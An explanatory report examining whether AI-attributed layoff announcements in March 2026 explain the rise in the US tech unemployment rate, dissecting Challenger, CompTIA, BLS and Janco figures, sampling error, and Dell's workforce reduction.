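# US tech unemployment and AI-attributed layoff announcements in March 2026

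## The two figures and the argument that joins them

In March 2026, employers in the United States announced 60,620 job cuts. They gave artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason for 15,341 of them, a quarter of the total and more than for any other reason. The unemployment rate for tech occupations that month was 3.9%, up from 3.8% in February. Tech occupations are computing jobs, such as software developer or support specialist, in any industry. The job-cut figures were published on 2 April and the unemployment rate on 3 April. Some readers have since combined them to argue that AI is putting tech workers out of work, and others to argue that it is not.

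The job-cut figure comes from the *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm counts job cuts that US-based employers have announced, whether or not they have happened. March's total was 25% above February's 48,307 and 78% below the 275,240 announced in March 2025, when 216,915 of the cuts were in government. After AI, the reasons employers cited most often in March 2026 were closings (13,931 cuts), restructuring (8,726) and market and economic conditions (6,597).

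Technology companies announced 18,720 cuts for all reasons combined, more than any other industry. The 15,341 figure counts AI-cited cuts, those for which Challenger records AI as the employer's reason, across all industries.

AI was the most-cited reason for job cuts in March, but it ranked fifth over the first quarter, with 27,645 cuts, or about 13% of the total. The firm's *October Challenger Report* (2025) counted 31,039 AI-attributed cuts for October 2025, about twice March's 15,341, although AI ranked second in October behind cost-cutting, at 50,437.

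The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put the national unemployment rate for people aged 16 and over at a seasonally adjusted 4.3% in March, with 7.2 million people unemployed. On the day BLS released that report, CompTIA (2026), a training and certification company, reported a 3.9% rate for tech workers, based on its analysis of BLS data. CompTIA's *Modest job growth, signs of future hiring intent* put the February tech rate at 3.8%. A year earlier the rate had been 3.1%, according to the BLS table of unemployment by occupation from which the tech rate is derived.

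CompTIA also reported that the number of people in tech occupations fell by 118,000 in March and that tech industry employment fell by 15,000. Tech industry employment covers all jobs at technology companies, including non-computing jobs. Advertised tech vacancies rose for the third month running, to more than 537,000.

### The two publishers

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells executive coaching and outplacement, a service that employers often buy to help the staff they dismiss find new jobs. It publishes its monthly count on the website where it offers these services, most recently in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) of 3 December. The firm's annual totals go back to 1989, but it has tracked AI as a reason only since 2023.

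CompTIA sells training courses and certificates in information technology, and has issued more than four million certificates to current and aspiring tech workers, among others. It called itself "the nonprofit association for the tech industry and workforce" in *Latest employment data shows little change in tech job market* (2024), but by 2026 it described itself as a provider of training and certification products.

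Each company therefore has a commercial interest related to its subject. News of layoffs draws attention to outplacement services, and a belief that tech careers are worth training for helps to sell certificates. These interests don't make either figure wrong. CompTIA's interest could affect which numbers it puts first and how it describes them, but the 3.9% unemployment rate comes from BLS. Challenger collects the layoff announcements and assigns the reasons itself, so its count doesn't have the same official backing.

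### How BLS counts unemployment

The unemployment rate comes from the household survey, formally the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS each month in about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask about work and job search during one reference week, generally the week containing the 12th. In March 2026 that was 8 to 14 March.

BLS uses the answers to place each person aged 16 or over in one of three groups. The employed did some paid work in the reference week, worked in their own business, worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business, or had a job from which they were temporarily absent. The unemployed were not employed that week, were available for work, and had made a specific effort to find a job in the four weeks ending with the reference week. People who expect their employer to recall them from a layoff count as unemployed even if they are not looking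 for work. Everyone else is outside the labour force, including people who would like a job but have stopped looking. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect the classification.

The labour force is the employed and the unemployed together, and the rate is a share of it:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

BLS published a seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate of 4.3% for March 2026. The unrounded rate is 4.26%, which is 7.239 million unemployed people divided by a labor force of 170.087 million (162.848 million employed plus the 7.239 million unemployed).

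An unemployment rate can fall even when nobody has found work, which matters when it is used as evidence about layoffs. An unemployed person who stops looking drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and this lowers the rate. The national estimates for March fit this pattern. From February, the number of unemployed people fell by 332,000 and the number of employed people fell by 64,000, while the rate fell from 4.4% to 4.3%. BLS described the change in unemployment as small, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for showing what happened to workers that month.

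In the separate employer survey, formally the Current Employment Statistics survey, BLS collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and estimates the number of jobs in each industry. It counts jobs, while the household survey counts people, so a person on two payrolls is counted twice. The employer survey produces no unemployment rate, but it is the source of the month's other headline number, a gain of 178,000 jobs across the economy. CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) takes tech occupations from the household survey and tech industry employment from the employer survey. The falls of 118,000 and 15,000 are therefore estimates of different things from different samples, and the smaller is not part of the larger.

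Employment rises and falls every year with the weather, the holidays and the school calendar. BLS estimates this regular pattern and removes it, so that other changes are easier to see. This seasonal adjustment can be large enough to alter a comparison. In February 2026 the national unemployment rate was 4.4% with it and 4.7% without. CompTIA's tech unemployment rate is not seasonally adjusted, so the right comparison is with the unadjusted national rate, although in March 2026 the choice between the two national rates made no difference.

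| | March 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts, all industries | 275,240 | 48,307 | 60,620 |
| Announced cuts, technology companies | 15,055 | 11,039 | 18,720 |
| Tech unemployment rate, not seasonally adjusted | 3.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| National rate, not seasonally adjusted | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| National rate, seasonally adjusted | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

The rows of the table are not all the same kind of quantity. Unemployment is a stock, a number of people in a given condition at one time. Announced cuts are a flow, a number of events over a period. Flows in and out change the stock:

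unemployed this month = unemployed last month + people who became unemployed − people who stopped being unemployed

Many people enter and leave unemployment each month even when the total hardly changes. About 2.1 million of the people unemployed in March had been unemployed for less than five weeks. Since the total still fell by 332,000, roughly 2.5 million others must have found work or stopped looking since February. Many people who become unemployed have not lost a job. Of the unemployed in March, 3.4 million had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 0.9 million had quit, and about 3 million were entering the labour force or returning to it. Dismissals are therefore only part of the flow into unemployment, and the change in the unemployment rate does not show how many there were in a month.

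### The argument from job cuts to tech unemployment

Several publications have compared the two kinds of figure. IT Brew's *February tech jobs numbers paint a complicated picture* (2026) did so a month earlier, using CompTIA's 3.8% and Challenger's count of cuts at technology companies. ERP Today's *US Tech Sector Lost Jobs in March, AI Enters Layoff Calculations* (2026) put the 3.9% next to Challenger's March report and asked whether AI was responsible. *Tech trembles as AI integration drives unemployment higher* (2026) makes the strongest claim, naming the rapid adoption of AI as the main cause of a weakening market for IT workers. It uses a different unemployment rate, published by the consulting firm Janco Associates, that rose from 3.6% in March to 3.8% in April.

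Articles of this kind seldom spell out the steps between the announcements and the unemployment rate. Written out in full, the argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Employers carry out the announced cuts, they do so in the United States, and the people who lose their jobs are tech workers.
2. AI caused the cuts.
3. The people dismissed become unemployed, and stay unemployed long enough for the household survey to count them.
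4. The rise in the tech unemployment rate is real and comes from layoffs of this kind.
5. Tech workers are therefore losing their advantage over other workers.

Each has some support. Evidence for the first includes the 52,050 job cuts that technology companies announced in the first quarter, their highest first-quarter total since 2023. CIO Dive reported that Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs at the start of the year and that the investment firm TD Cowen expected layoffs at Oracle to affect 30,000 workers.

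Andy Challenger, the workplace expert at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, supports the second premise. He said in the March report that companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs", and added that AI can replace coding functions at technology companies. Companies may therefore cut jobs to fund AI or because AI can do the work, and the argument usually doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Bloomberg Law's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) gave the first, presenting investment in AI as the reason for leaner staffing.

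The difficulty of finding work supports the third premise. Andy Challenger said in the October report that people losing their jobs were taking longer to find new ones. Laura Ullrich, director of economic research at the Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, told CIO Dive in April that in many sectors it had become much harder for an unemployed person to get a job. BLS found that 25.4% of the unemployed in March had been out of work for 27 weeks or more.

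The fourth and fifth premises rest on a comparison of March 2026 with March 2025. Over that year the tech unemployment rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the national rate, also unadjusted, rose by 0.1. The tech gap, which is the national rate minus the tech rate, therefore shrank from 1.1 points to 0.4. If tech workers' advantage is their lower risk of unemployment, they lost well over half of it within a year, judging by these two months' figures.

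If any of the first four premises fails, this argument no longer supports the fifth, though the fifth could still be true. For example, tech workers could be losing ground because companies have stopped hiring them, with AI-cited layoffs playing little part. The fourth premise could also fail even if the second were true of every cut in Challenger's count, if the workers affected found other jobs within a few weeks.

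### The opposite inference

Other readers start from the same two numbers and conclude that the announcements mean little. In March, employers cited AI more than any other reason for cutting jobs, and the tech unemployment rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point. These readers reason that if AI had been putting large numbers of tech workers out of work, the rate would have risen more. The headline of *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, October 2026) makes the same argument, contrasting a later and larger count of AI-attributed cuts with labour data that do not support it.

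The scale of the cuts supports this reading, since the 15,341 AI-cited cuts equal about 0.2% of the 7.2 million people who were unemployed in March, and all 60,620 announced cuts equal less than 1%. Advertised vacancies for tech workers were 8.9% higher than a year before, which suggests that demand had not collapsed. Seth Robinson, who runs industry research at CompTIA, saw "signs of stabilizing" in the tech labour market. Ullrich's comments to CIO Dive also partly support this reading, because she said that a worker's probability of becoming unemployed had not risen that much. Later figures strengthen the sceptics' case. The tech unemployment rate fell to 3.5% in April and 3.1% in May, according to Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026).

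This inference also depends on premises, and its supporters leave theirs unstated about as often as the other side does. They assume that layoffs on the announced scale would noticeably raise the tech unemployment rate soon after the announcements, and that the people losing their jobs work in the occupations the rate covers. They also treat the small rise as the whole effect, although the rate might have fallen that month without any layoffs.

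Both camps expect announced cuts to raise unemployment among tech workers, and both look for the effect in the tech unemployment rate. They disagree about which months to compare. One camp compares March 2026 with March 2025 and takes the rise of 0.8 percentage points as confirmation, while the other compares it with February and takes the rise of 0.1 points as refutation.

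## What the tech unemployment rate measures

The 3.9% tech unemployment rate is the BLS rate for "computer and mathematical occupations", which CompTIA relabels "tech" without changing the number. BLS publishes it monthly in Table A-30, which lists unemployment by occupation. In March 2026, the table showed 267,000 unemployed people in these occupations, up from 221,000 a year earlier, when the rate was 3.1%. The figures match in other months too. CompTIA (2025) gave tech unemployment rates of 3.5% for April 2025 and 3.4% for May, and the same values appear in YCharts' *US Unemployment Rate* (2025), a financial-data site's copy of the BLS series.

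"Tech" describes most of the computer and mathematical occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal list of occupations. The group includes software developers, systems analysts, network administrators, security analysts and support specialists, but also actuaries, statisticians and mathematicians. It excludes managers of IT departments, who are classified as managers, and computer hardware engineers, who are classified as engineers. CompTIA advises readers to treat its monthly data as a proxy because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish every IT category each month.

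### The number of people behind the rate

Table A-30 does not give the size of the tech labour force, but the number of unemployed people and the rate imply it:

labour force = unemployed ÷ rate = 267,000 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 6,850,000

BLS rounds the rate to one decimal place, so the true labour force could be from about 6.76 to 6.94 million. Subtracting the unemployed leaves roughly 6.58 million people in work. The method can be checked for March 2025, when *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*, from BLS, puts the number employed in these occupations at 6,866,000. Adding the 221,000 unemployed makes a labour force of 7,087,000. Dividing 221,000 by the 3.1% rate gives 7.13 million, within 1% of that total.

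A tenth of a percentage point in the tech unemployment rate is about 6,850 people. Over the year to March 2026, the number of unemployed tech workers rose by 46,000 and the tech labour force shrank by about 240,000. Part of the shrinkage may come from the new population estimates that BLS brings in each January. If the labour force had stayed at its March 2025 size, the rate would have been 3.8% with 267,000 people unemployed. The smaller labour force therefore accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.8-point rise, and the increase in unemployed people accounts for the rest.

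CompTIA reported that tech employment fell by 118,000 from February to March. If all those people had become unemployed tech workers, the tech unemployment rate would have risen by about 1.7 points, but it rose by 0.1. February's rate of 3.8% and employment of about 6.7 million imply roughly 265,000 unemployed tech workers that month, which is the same as March's 267,000 after allowing for rounding. Almost none of the 118,000 were therefore counted as unemployed tech workers. They moved to other occupations, stopped looking for work, or never left their jobs and were counted as losses because of sampling error.

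### Who is in the rate and who is not

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) classifies employed people by the job they hold, or by the one in which they worked the most hours during the reference week if they have several. It classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, according to its *Technical Documentation*. The tech unemployment rate therefore covers people whose current or most recent job was a tech job, regardless of their degrees or the kind of job they are looking for.

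The tech unemployment rate could stay almost unchanged even if entry-level hiring collapsed, because unemployed people are classified by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked and is looking for a first job adds to the national rate but belongs to no occupation. BLS counted 610,000 unemployed people without work experience in March 2026, of whom 118,000 were aged 20 to 24 and 183,000 were 25 or over. A graduate who waited tables last summer and now applies for developer jobs counts as an unemployed food-service worker. An unemployed graduate counts as a tech worker only if their last job was in computing, such as a paid internship.

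A developer who loses a job and starts driving for a delivery firm counts as an employed driver, because any paid work in the reference week counts as employment. The developer is then no longer part of the tech labour force. If they later lose the driving job, they count as an unemployed driver, even if they are applying only for software jobs.

The tech unemployment rate groups workers by occupation, not by their employer's industry. A programmer laid off by a bank therefore counts as an unemployed tech worker, while a recruiter laid off by a software company is counted under business and financial operations occupations, where unemployment was 2.2% in March 2026.

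A contractor between projects counts as employed if they did a few hours of paid work during the reference week. A contractor who did no work that week, but is available and has looked for work in the past four weeks, is unemployed. The BLS release includes them among unemployed people who completed temporary jobs, a group of 678,000 across all occupations in March, before seasonal adjustment. A contractor who did no work that week and is only waiting for a client to call is outside the labour force, because a gap between contracts is not one of the temporary absences that BLS counts as employment.

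People who have stopped looking for work are also outside the labour force. In March about 1.9 million people, 325,000 more than in February, wanted a job, were available and had looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. BLS does not show how many of them last worked in tech.

BLS counts people as unemployed if they are on layoff and expect to be recalled, whether or not they are looking for work. CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* incorrectly states in its notes that furloughed workers who expect to return to their employer don't count as unemployed because they may not be looking for work.

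Under these rules, a fall in the rate doesn't show whether tech hiring has recovered or workers have left tech, because both lower the rate by nearly the same amount. If 10,000 of the 267,000 unemployed tech workers found new tech jobs, the rate would fall from 3.90% to 3.75%. If they all became drivers or stopped looking for work instead, it would fall to 3.76%.

### Sampling error

The household survey covers roughly 60,000 households, very few of which include an unemployed tech worker. The 267,000 unemployed tech workers make up about one in 1,030 people aged 16 and over. If every household had two people of that age and responded to the survey, the sample would contain fewer than 120 unemployed tech workers. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the tech rate would correspond to about three people in the sample.

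BLS expresses this uncertainty as a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another. A 90% confidence interval, the level BLS normally uses, runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a formula for rates:

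standard error = √[ (α + βy) ÷ y × p × (100 − p) ]

Here p is the rate in percent and y is the number of people in the tech labour force, the base for that rate. The parameters α and β vary by type of statistic. An exact interval would need the values for occupations, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps in a spreadsheet listed in its *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. Two approximations give a reasonable idea of the interval's size.

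One starts from a standard error that BLS has published for a larger group. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, people with at least a bachelor's degree have an unemployment rate of 2.8% and a standard error of 0.13. Their labour force is about 67.4 million, roughly ten times the size of the tech labour force. Sampling error grows as the group shrinks, in proportion to the square root of the difference in size, and it also depends on the rate:

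0.13 × √(67.4 ÷ 6.85) × √[ (3.9 × 96.1) ÷ (2.8 × 97.2) ] ≈ 0.48

Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of about 0.8 points, and a 90% interval for the tech rate of about 3.1% to 4.7%.

The other approximation uses the formula with the parameters from BLS's worked example for unemployed men, α = 1050.17 and β = 0.00000883. It gives a standard error of 0.25 points and an interval of about 3.5% to 4.3%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the parameters reflect the survey as it was in 2015 and give a standard error of 0.08 for graduates, well below the 0.13 that BLS now publishes. The interval of 3.1% to 4.7% may be somewhat too wide, because when β is positive a large group has more error for its size than a small one. The real margin of error is probably between 0.4 and 0.8 points, and closer to 0.8.

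The change from 3.8% in February to 3.9% in March is too small to show whether tech unemployment rose or held steady. According to BLS, when national unemployment is around 6%, the 90% interval for a monthly change in the national rate is about plus or minus 0.3 points. A change of 0.1 points would be too small to stand out even in the national rate, which is based on a labour force 25 times as large. Scaling the BLS figure to the tech labour force gives a margin of a full point or more.

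If the two months' samples were independent, the rise from 3.1% to 3.9% over the year would be significant at the 90% level on the narrower set of errors, which requires a change of more than about 0.5 points, but not on the wider set, which requires more than about 1.0. However, the samples overlap because BLS interviews the same households several times over 16 months, so it advises against using its published standard errors to compare months less than 17 months apart. Overlap usually makes the estimated change more precise, which slightly strengthens the case for a real rise. At most, these two months support the conclusion that tech unemployment probably rose.

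The figures for men and women show how unsteady the series is. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation and sex*, the women's rate was 5.0% in March 2024, 2.5% in March 2025 and 5.0% in March 2026. Women made up about 27% of the tech labour force in March 2025, so the doubling of their rate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the overall rise over the following year. Their risk of unemployment is unlikely to have halved and then doubled, and some of the apparent rise to March 2026 may only reflect an unusually low estimate the year before. The men's rate went from 2.2% to 3.3% to 3.6%, which looks more like a trend.

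Tech unemployment was almost certainly higher in March 2026 than in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation and sex* lists annual averages for the same occupations of 1.9% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023. These averages are much more precise than a monthly rate because they pool twelve months of interviews. The March 2026 rate was 1.8 points above the 2023 average, more than twice the wider margin for a single month. Most of that increase had happened by March 2025, before the AI-cited cuts of 2026.

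### Swings in tech employment

CompTIA's estimates of tech employment are even harder to use month by month. CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three year high* reports a gain of 260,000 tech workers in April, after the fall of 118,000 in March. The April gain is far more likely to be sampling error than real growth. A real gain of that size would have increased the number of tech workers by 4% in a month, and it would be more than twice the 115,000 jobs that the whole economy added in April, by the employer survey's estimate. In the household survey, which CompTIA uses for this series, total employment before seasonal adjustment rose by only 17,000, so all other occupations together would have had to lose nearly as many workers as tech gained.

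BLS considers a monthly change in total household employment statistically significant only when it reaches about 650,000. The margin of error for one occupational group is smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the group's size. CompTIA warns that monthly occupation data are volatile and advises looking at longer periods. Tech employment fell in March but more than recovered in April, for a net gain of 142,000 over the two months. Attributing the March fall to AI layoffs would also require explaining the April recovery.

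CIO Dive reported in April that the number of tech roles had fallen for the second month in a row, but this seems to be a mistake. CompTIA's published figures show a fall of 2,000 in January and a gain of 60,000 in February, so the fall in March followed a monthly gain. CompTIA's first estimate for the tech industry series also showed a gain in February, of 5,100 jobs.

The other discrepancy concerns the number of tech workers. CompTIA's *Job postings for future hiring a positive* (2026) put the number of people in tech occupations at more than 6.6 million in January, but CompTIA's estimate for May was 5.9 million. The monthly changes it reported in between were +60,000, −118,000, +260,000 and +69,000, a total gain of 271,000, which would bring the May figure to about 6.9 million. The labour force implied by Table A-30 also supports the higher figure. CompTIA's changes put tech employment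 at about 6.54 million in March, close to the 6.58 million derived from the BLS rate. The 5.9 million is therefore either an error or a count on a different basis, perhaps with a narrower list of occupations, and does not show that tech employment fell by 700,000 between January and May.

### Tech workers, technology companies and the information industry

Tech industry employment fell by 15,000 in March, about 0.3% of a workforce of more than 5.2 million. CompTIA put the largest loss, 13,200 jobs, in IT services, custom software and systems design. These estimates come from the employer survey, which is much larger than the survey used for tech occupations and samples about 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs. Its monthly changes are therefore more reliable than those in tech occupation employment, but they cover tech industry employees, whatever their job, rather than people in tech occupations.

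CompTIA's definition of the tech industry is also broad. In May the industry included 2.37 million jobs in IT services and custom software, 993,000 in the manufacture of computers, semiconductors and components, 574,000 in telecommunications, 466,000 in cloud infrastructure and data processing, and 181,000 in search, platforms and other information services.

A third CompTIA count, "net tech employment", combines the tech industry and tech occupations. CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI* (2026) forecasts that this count will grow by about 185,000 in 2026, to nearly 9.8 million, which implies a starting point of about 9.6 million. In the January figures, tech occupations and the tech industry add up to nearly 11.9 million. If the combined total counts each person once, about 2.2 million people must belong to both groups. Only about a third of tech workers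 would then work for technology companies, or about a quarter if the true number of tech workers is 5.9 million. Layoffs at technology companies directly affect a minority of the people the tech unemployment rate covers, and many of the people those companies dismiss fall outside it.

BLS publishes an unemployment rate for the "information" industry, which readers can easily mistake for the tech industry. It includes software publishers, telecommunications and data processing, but also newspapers, film studios, record companies and broadcasters. BLS counts companies that write custom software or design computer systems under professional and business services instead. In IT Brew's *Tech unemployment went up in January* (2025), Steven Ostrowski, CompTIA's director of corporate communications, said that tech professionals make up 23% of the information workforce. The industry's labour force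 was about 2.6 million in March 2026, so at that share it would contain around 600,000 tech professionals, fewer than one in ten of those covered by the tech unemployment rate.

In March 2026 the unemployment rate in the information industry was 3.6%, with 94,000 people unemployed, according to BLS. A year earlier it was 5.0%, with 133,000 unemployed. The information rate fell by 1.4 points over the same year in which the tech unemployment rate rose by 0.8 points, so the two rates can be used to support opposite conclusions about AI and tech jobs.

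### Rival "IT unemployment" rates

Janco Associates' unemployment rate for "IT professionals" often differs widely from CompTIA's. For January 2025, Janco reported 5.7% and CompTIA reported 2.9%. Janco told IT Brew that it used "a more granular metric" covering IT professionals rather than everyone at IT companies. But when IT Brew asked about the 5.7% figure, Janco pointed to the BLS numbers for the information sector, where the rate was also 5.7%.

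Janco's rate also matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' information rate in other months. *IT Unemployment Rate Jumps to 5.5%*, by Janco's chief executive (Janulaitis, 2025), gives a rate of 4.6% for April 2025, the month before the jump. Janco's rate for April 2026 was 3.8%. The Bureau's release for April 2026 lists the same information rates for those two months (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

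| Month | Tech unemployment rate (CompTIA) | Information industry rate (BLS) | "IT" unemployment rate (Janco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| April 2025 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| March 2026 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| April 2026 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Four exact matches leave little doubt that Janco's figure is the unemployment rate for the information industry. It includes unemployed camera operators and newspaper sales staff, and excludes programmers who have lost jobs at banks or hospitals. This coverage doesn't make the number wrong, but it means the figure is not the unemployment rate of IT professionals.

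*Tech trembles as AI integration drives unemployment higher* based its headline on the rise in Janco's rate between March and April 2026. In the BLS tables, that rise is an increase from 94,000 to 98,000 unemployed people in the information industry, where most workers are not tech workers. The change is too small to detect, because the method used above for the tech rate gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single month's information rate, six times the rise. Over the same month, the unemployment rate for people in tech occupations fell from 3.9% to 3.5%.

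The unemployment rate in the information industry reached 6.4% in October 2026, with 171,000 people unemployed (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Unemployed people by industry and class of worker, not seasonally adjusted*, 2026). BLS has no October 2025 figure for comparison because a federal government shutdown prevented it from collecting the data. The rate rose 2.8 points from March, which exceeds even a generous margin of error of about two points, so the increase is probably more than sampling error. Some of it could be seasonal, because the series is not seasonally adjusted. The total does not show whether the additional unemployed people came from software, telecommunications or film production.

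## What an announced job cut counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts a job cut when it becomes public. The job may have ended months earlier, may last until 2030, or may never be cut. It is sometimes vacant, and anyone who holds it need not be a tech worker or live in the United States.

### How Challenger builds the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas evidently works from what employers, unions and journalists make public, though its monthly reports explain its method only in footnotes and in remarks about particular employers. The *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) attributes most of that month's technology total to a reduction at Dell, which the firm took from Dell's annual filing. The *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) discusses Visa's announcement of a 7% reduction, and 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. For the nursing jobs, it cites a union press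 release and a news article.

Two outside descriptions make Challenger's count sound narrower than it is. *Challenger Job-Cut Report*, a guide from CME Group, which runs Chicago's futures exchanges, says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Those records may well be one source, but Dell's filing and the Montefiore press release show that there are others. O'Reilly's handbook entry *Corporate Layoff Announcements* limits the count to public companies, yet Challenger's March table includes 5,258 cuts in education, 1,127 in government and 513 at non-profits.

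CME Group also warns that the count leaves out jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period. The Montefiore entry shows that a batch of 12 can be counted if someone publicises it, but a company that dismisses a few people each week without comment probably won't appear.

Announced job cuts can include voluntary departures and unfilled positions. According to a footnote in the March report, employers identify some reductions as workers who will take early retirement or other inducements to leave. Challenger also lists "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" as a reason, with 361 cuts in March and 9,819 by the end of July. CME Group (2026) notes that an employer may be eliminating vacancies or openings it had only planned, and that some cuts never take place if circumstances change. A company that cancels 500 unfilled positions can add 500 to the total without anyone losing a job.

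Challenger assigns a cut to the month it becomes public. When the January 2026 total came out at 108,435, Andy Challenger said employers had set most of those plans at the end of 2025, Blumenfeld reported. For reductions that employers announce as a range or over several years, the firm writes in a footnote to its July report that it "records the announced figure". It doesn't specify there which end of a range it uses, or how it converts a percentage such as Visa's into a number of jobs. It could apply the percentage to a company's worldwide workforce or only to its US workforce, with very different results.

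The firm does not revise past data, according to O'Reilly's handbook, and March's total was still 60,620 in the July report. A cut that an employer later cancels therefore probably stays in the count.

The firm also does not adjust the count for the season, although Andy Challenger said in the report on January's cuts that the first quarter generally brings many. The running totals contain occasional errors. The PDF of the March report gives 107,094 AI-cited cuts since 2023, while the web version by Blumenfeld gives 99,470. The lower number is right, because it equals the 71,825 cuts recorded by the end of 2025 plus the 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026. The higher number exceeds it by 7,624, exactly the number of AI-cited cuts in January, so someone seems to have added January twice.

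Each cut counts under one of 30 industries, based on the employer's business and not the worker's occupation. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* lists January's two largest announcements as 30,000 cuts at the delivery company UPS, under transportation, and 16,000 at Amazon, under technology. Laying off a programmer at UPS would count as a transportation cut, and laying off a recruiter at Amazon would count as a technology cut.

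Challenger's state figures are a poor guide to where people lost jobs, because it assigns each cut to the site of the layoff or the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement names. Georgia had 33,935 cuts in the first quarter, up from 564 a year earlier. Those appear to include most or all of UPS's 30,000 announced cuts, since the company has its headquarters near Atlanta, although it delivers parcels in every state.

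### March and the first quarter by industry

Technology companies announced 18,720 cuts in March and 52,050 in the first quarter, up 40% on a year earlier. The first-quarter total for all industries was 217,362, down 56%. That fall comes almost entirely from the federal government, whose workforce the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting in early 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, including cuts among federal contractors.

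| Announced cuts | March 2025 | March 2026 | First quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Change, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 15,055 | 18,720 | 37,097 | 52,050 | +40% |
| Government | 216,915 | 1,127 | 279,445 | 2,270 | −99% |
| All other industries | 43,270 | 40,773 | 180,510 | 163,042 | −10% |
| Total | 275,240 | 60,620 | 497,052 | 217,362 | −56% |

Excluding government, announced job cuts in the first quarter fell by only 1% from a year earlier, from 217,607 to 215,092. In March alone, they rose by 2%, compared with a 78% fall when government is included. Technology companies accounted for 24% of the first-quarter cuts outside government, up from 17% a year earlier.

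A few large employers dominate the industry totals. UPS alone supplied about 93% of the 32,241 transportation cuts. Amazon's 16,000 cuts and Dell's roughly 11,000 make up about half of the technology total for the quarter. Excluding Dell lowers the year-over-year rise in technology cuts from 40% to 11%. Early 2025 also had large announcements, so 11% is not a fair estimate of the trend, but the difference shows how much the growth rate depends on when one company discloses its cuts. According to Blumenfeld, technology cuts were up 67% on 2025 by the end of July, but 16% by the end of November.

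Challenger's technology category is also narrower than CompTIA's tech industry, because Challenger has separate categories for telecommunications (688 cuts in March) and electronics (1,050).

### Dell's cuts in the year before March

Dell had a workforce of approximately 97,000 on 30 January 2026, according to Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators. That was down from 108,000 a year earlier (CFO Dive, 2026). Dell filed the report on 16 March, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* (2026), and Challenger included the reduction in its March count.

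The jobs had disappeared between February 2025 and January 2026. When Dell filed, the last workers to leave had been gone for more than six weeks and the first for more than a year. Anyone who left in spring 2025 and was still unemployed in March 2026 was already unemployed in February, so those departures cannot explain a rise in unemployment between the two months.

The 11,000 is the difference between two headcounts, not a count of dismissals. Dell attributed the decline to cost measures that included reorganisations and limits on external hiring. If a company doesn't replace people who resign or retire, its headcount falls without a layoff. Fox 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* (2026) noted that Dell had not said how many people it laid off or which roles it cut. The sale of Secureworks, a cybersecurity subsidiary, may also have contributed to the decline. It took effect on 3 February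 2025, in the first days of the financial year, so any Secureworks staff included in the 108,000 would have left Dell's headcount through the sale.

Many people left Dell with severance pay. The company recorded $569 million in severance charges for the year, down from $693 million the year before, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026). Most of the charges fell under selling, general and administrative expenses, which cover areas such as sales, marketing and finance. Research and development, where most of Dell's software engineers probably work, came third, after the cost of producing goods and services. Severance charges depend on pay and length of service as well as on how many people leave, but this pattern makes it unlikely that most of the people who left were tech workers.

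Dell did not break down the decline by country. It operates in more than 170 countries and has its own factories in the United States, Malaysia, China, Brazil, India, Poland and Ireland. Challenger nevertheless seems to have attributed the whole reduction to Texas, where Dell has its headquarters. Texas had 15,793 announced cuts in March, compared with 1,560 in January and February combined. The count for US-based employers may therefore include thousands of jobs abroad.

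Challenger did not publish the reason it recorded for Dell's cuts. If Dell made up most of the 18,720 technology cuts, it accounted for more than 9,360. Only AI, with 15,341 cuts, and closings, with 13,931, were large enough in March to include that many. Unless Challenger split Dell's cuts between several reasons, it must have recorded them under one of those two.

Dell's 11,000 job cuts were much more likely counted under AI than under closings. Dell described no closure on that scale. Without those cuts, closings would total about 2,900, compared with an average of 11,700 a month in January and February, while AI would total about 4,300, close to February's 4,680. But in its account of its workforce, Dell did not name AI as a cause of the reduction. The closest it came was a reference to "business modernization initiatives".

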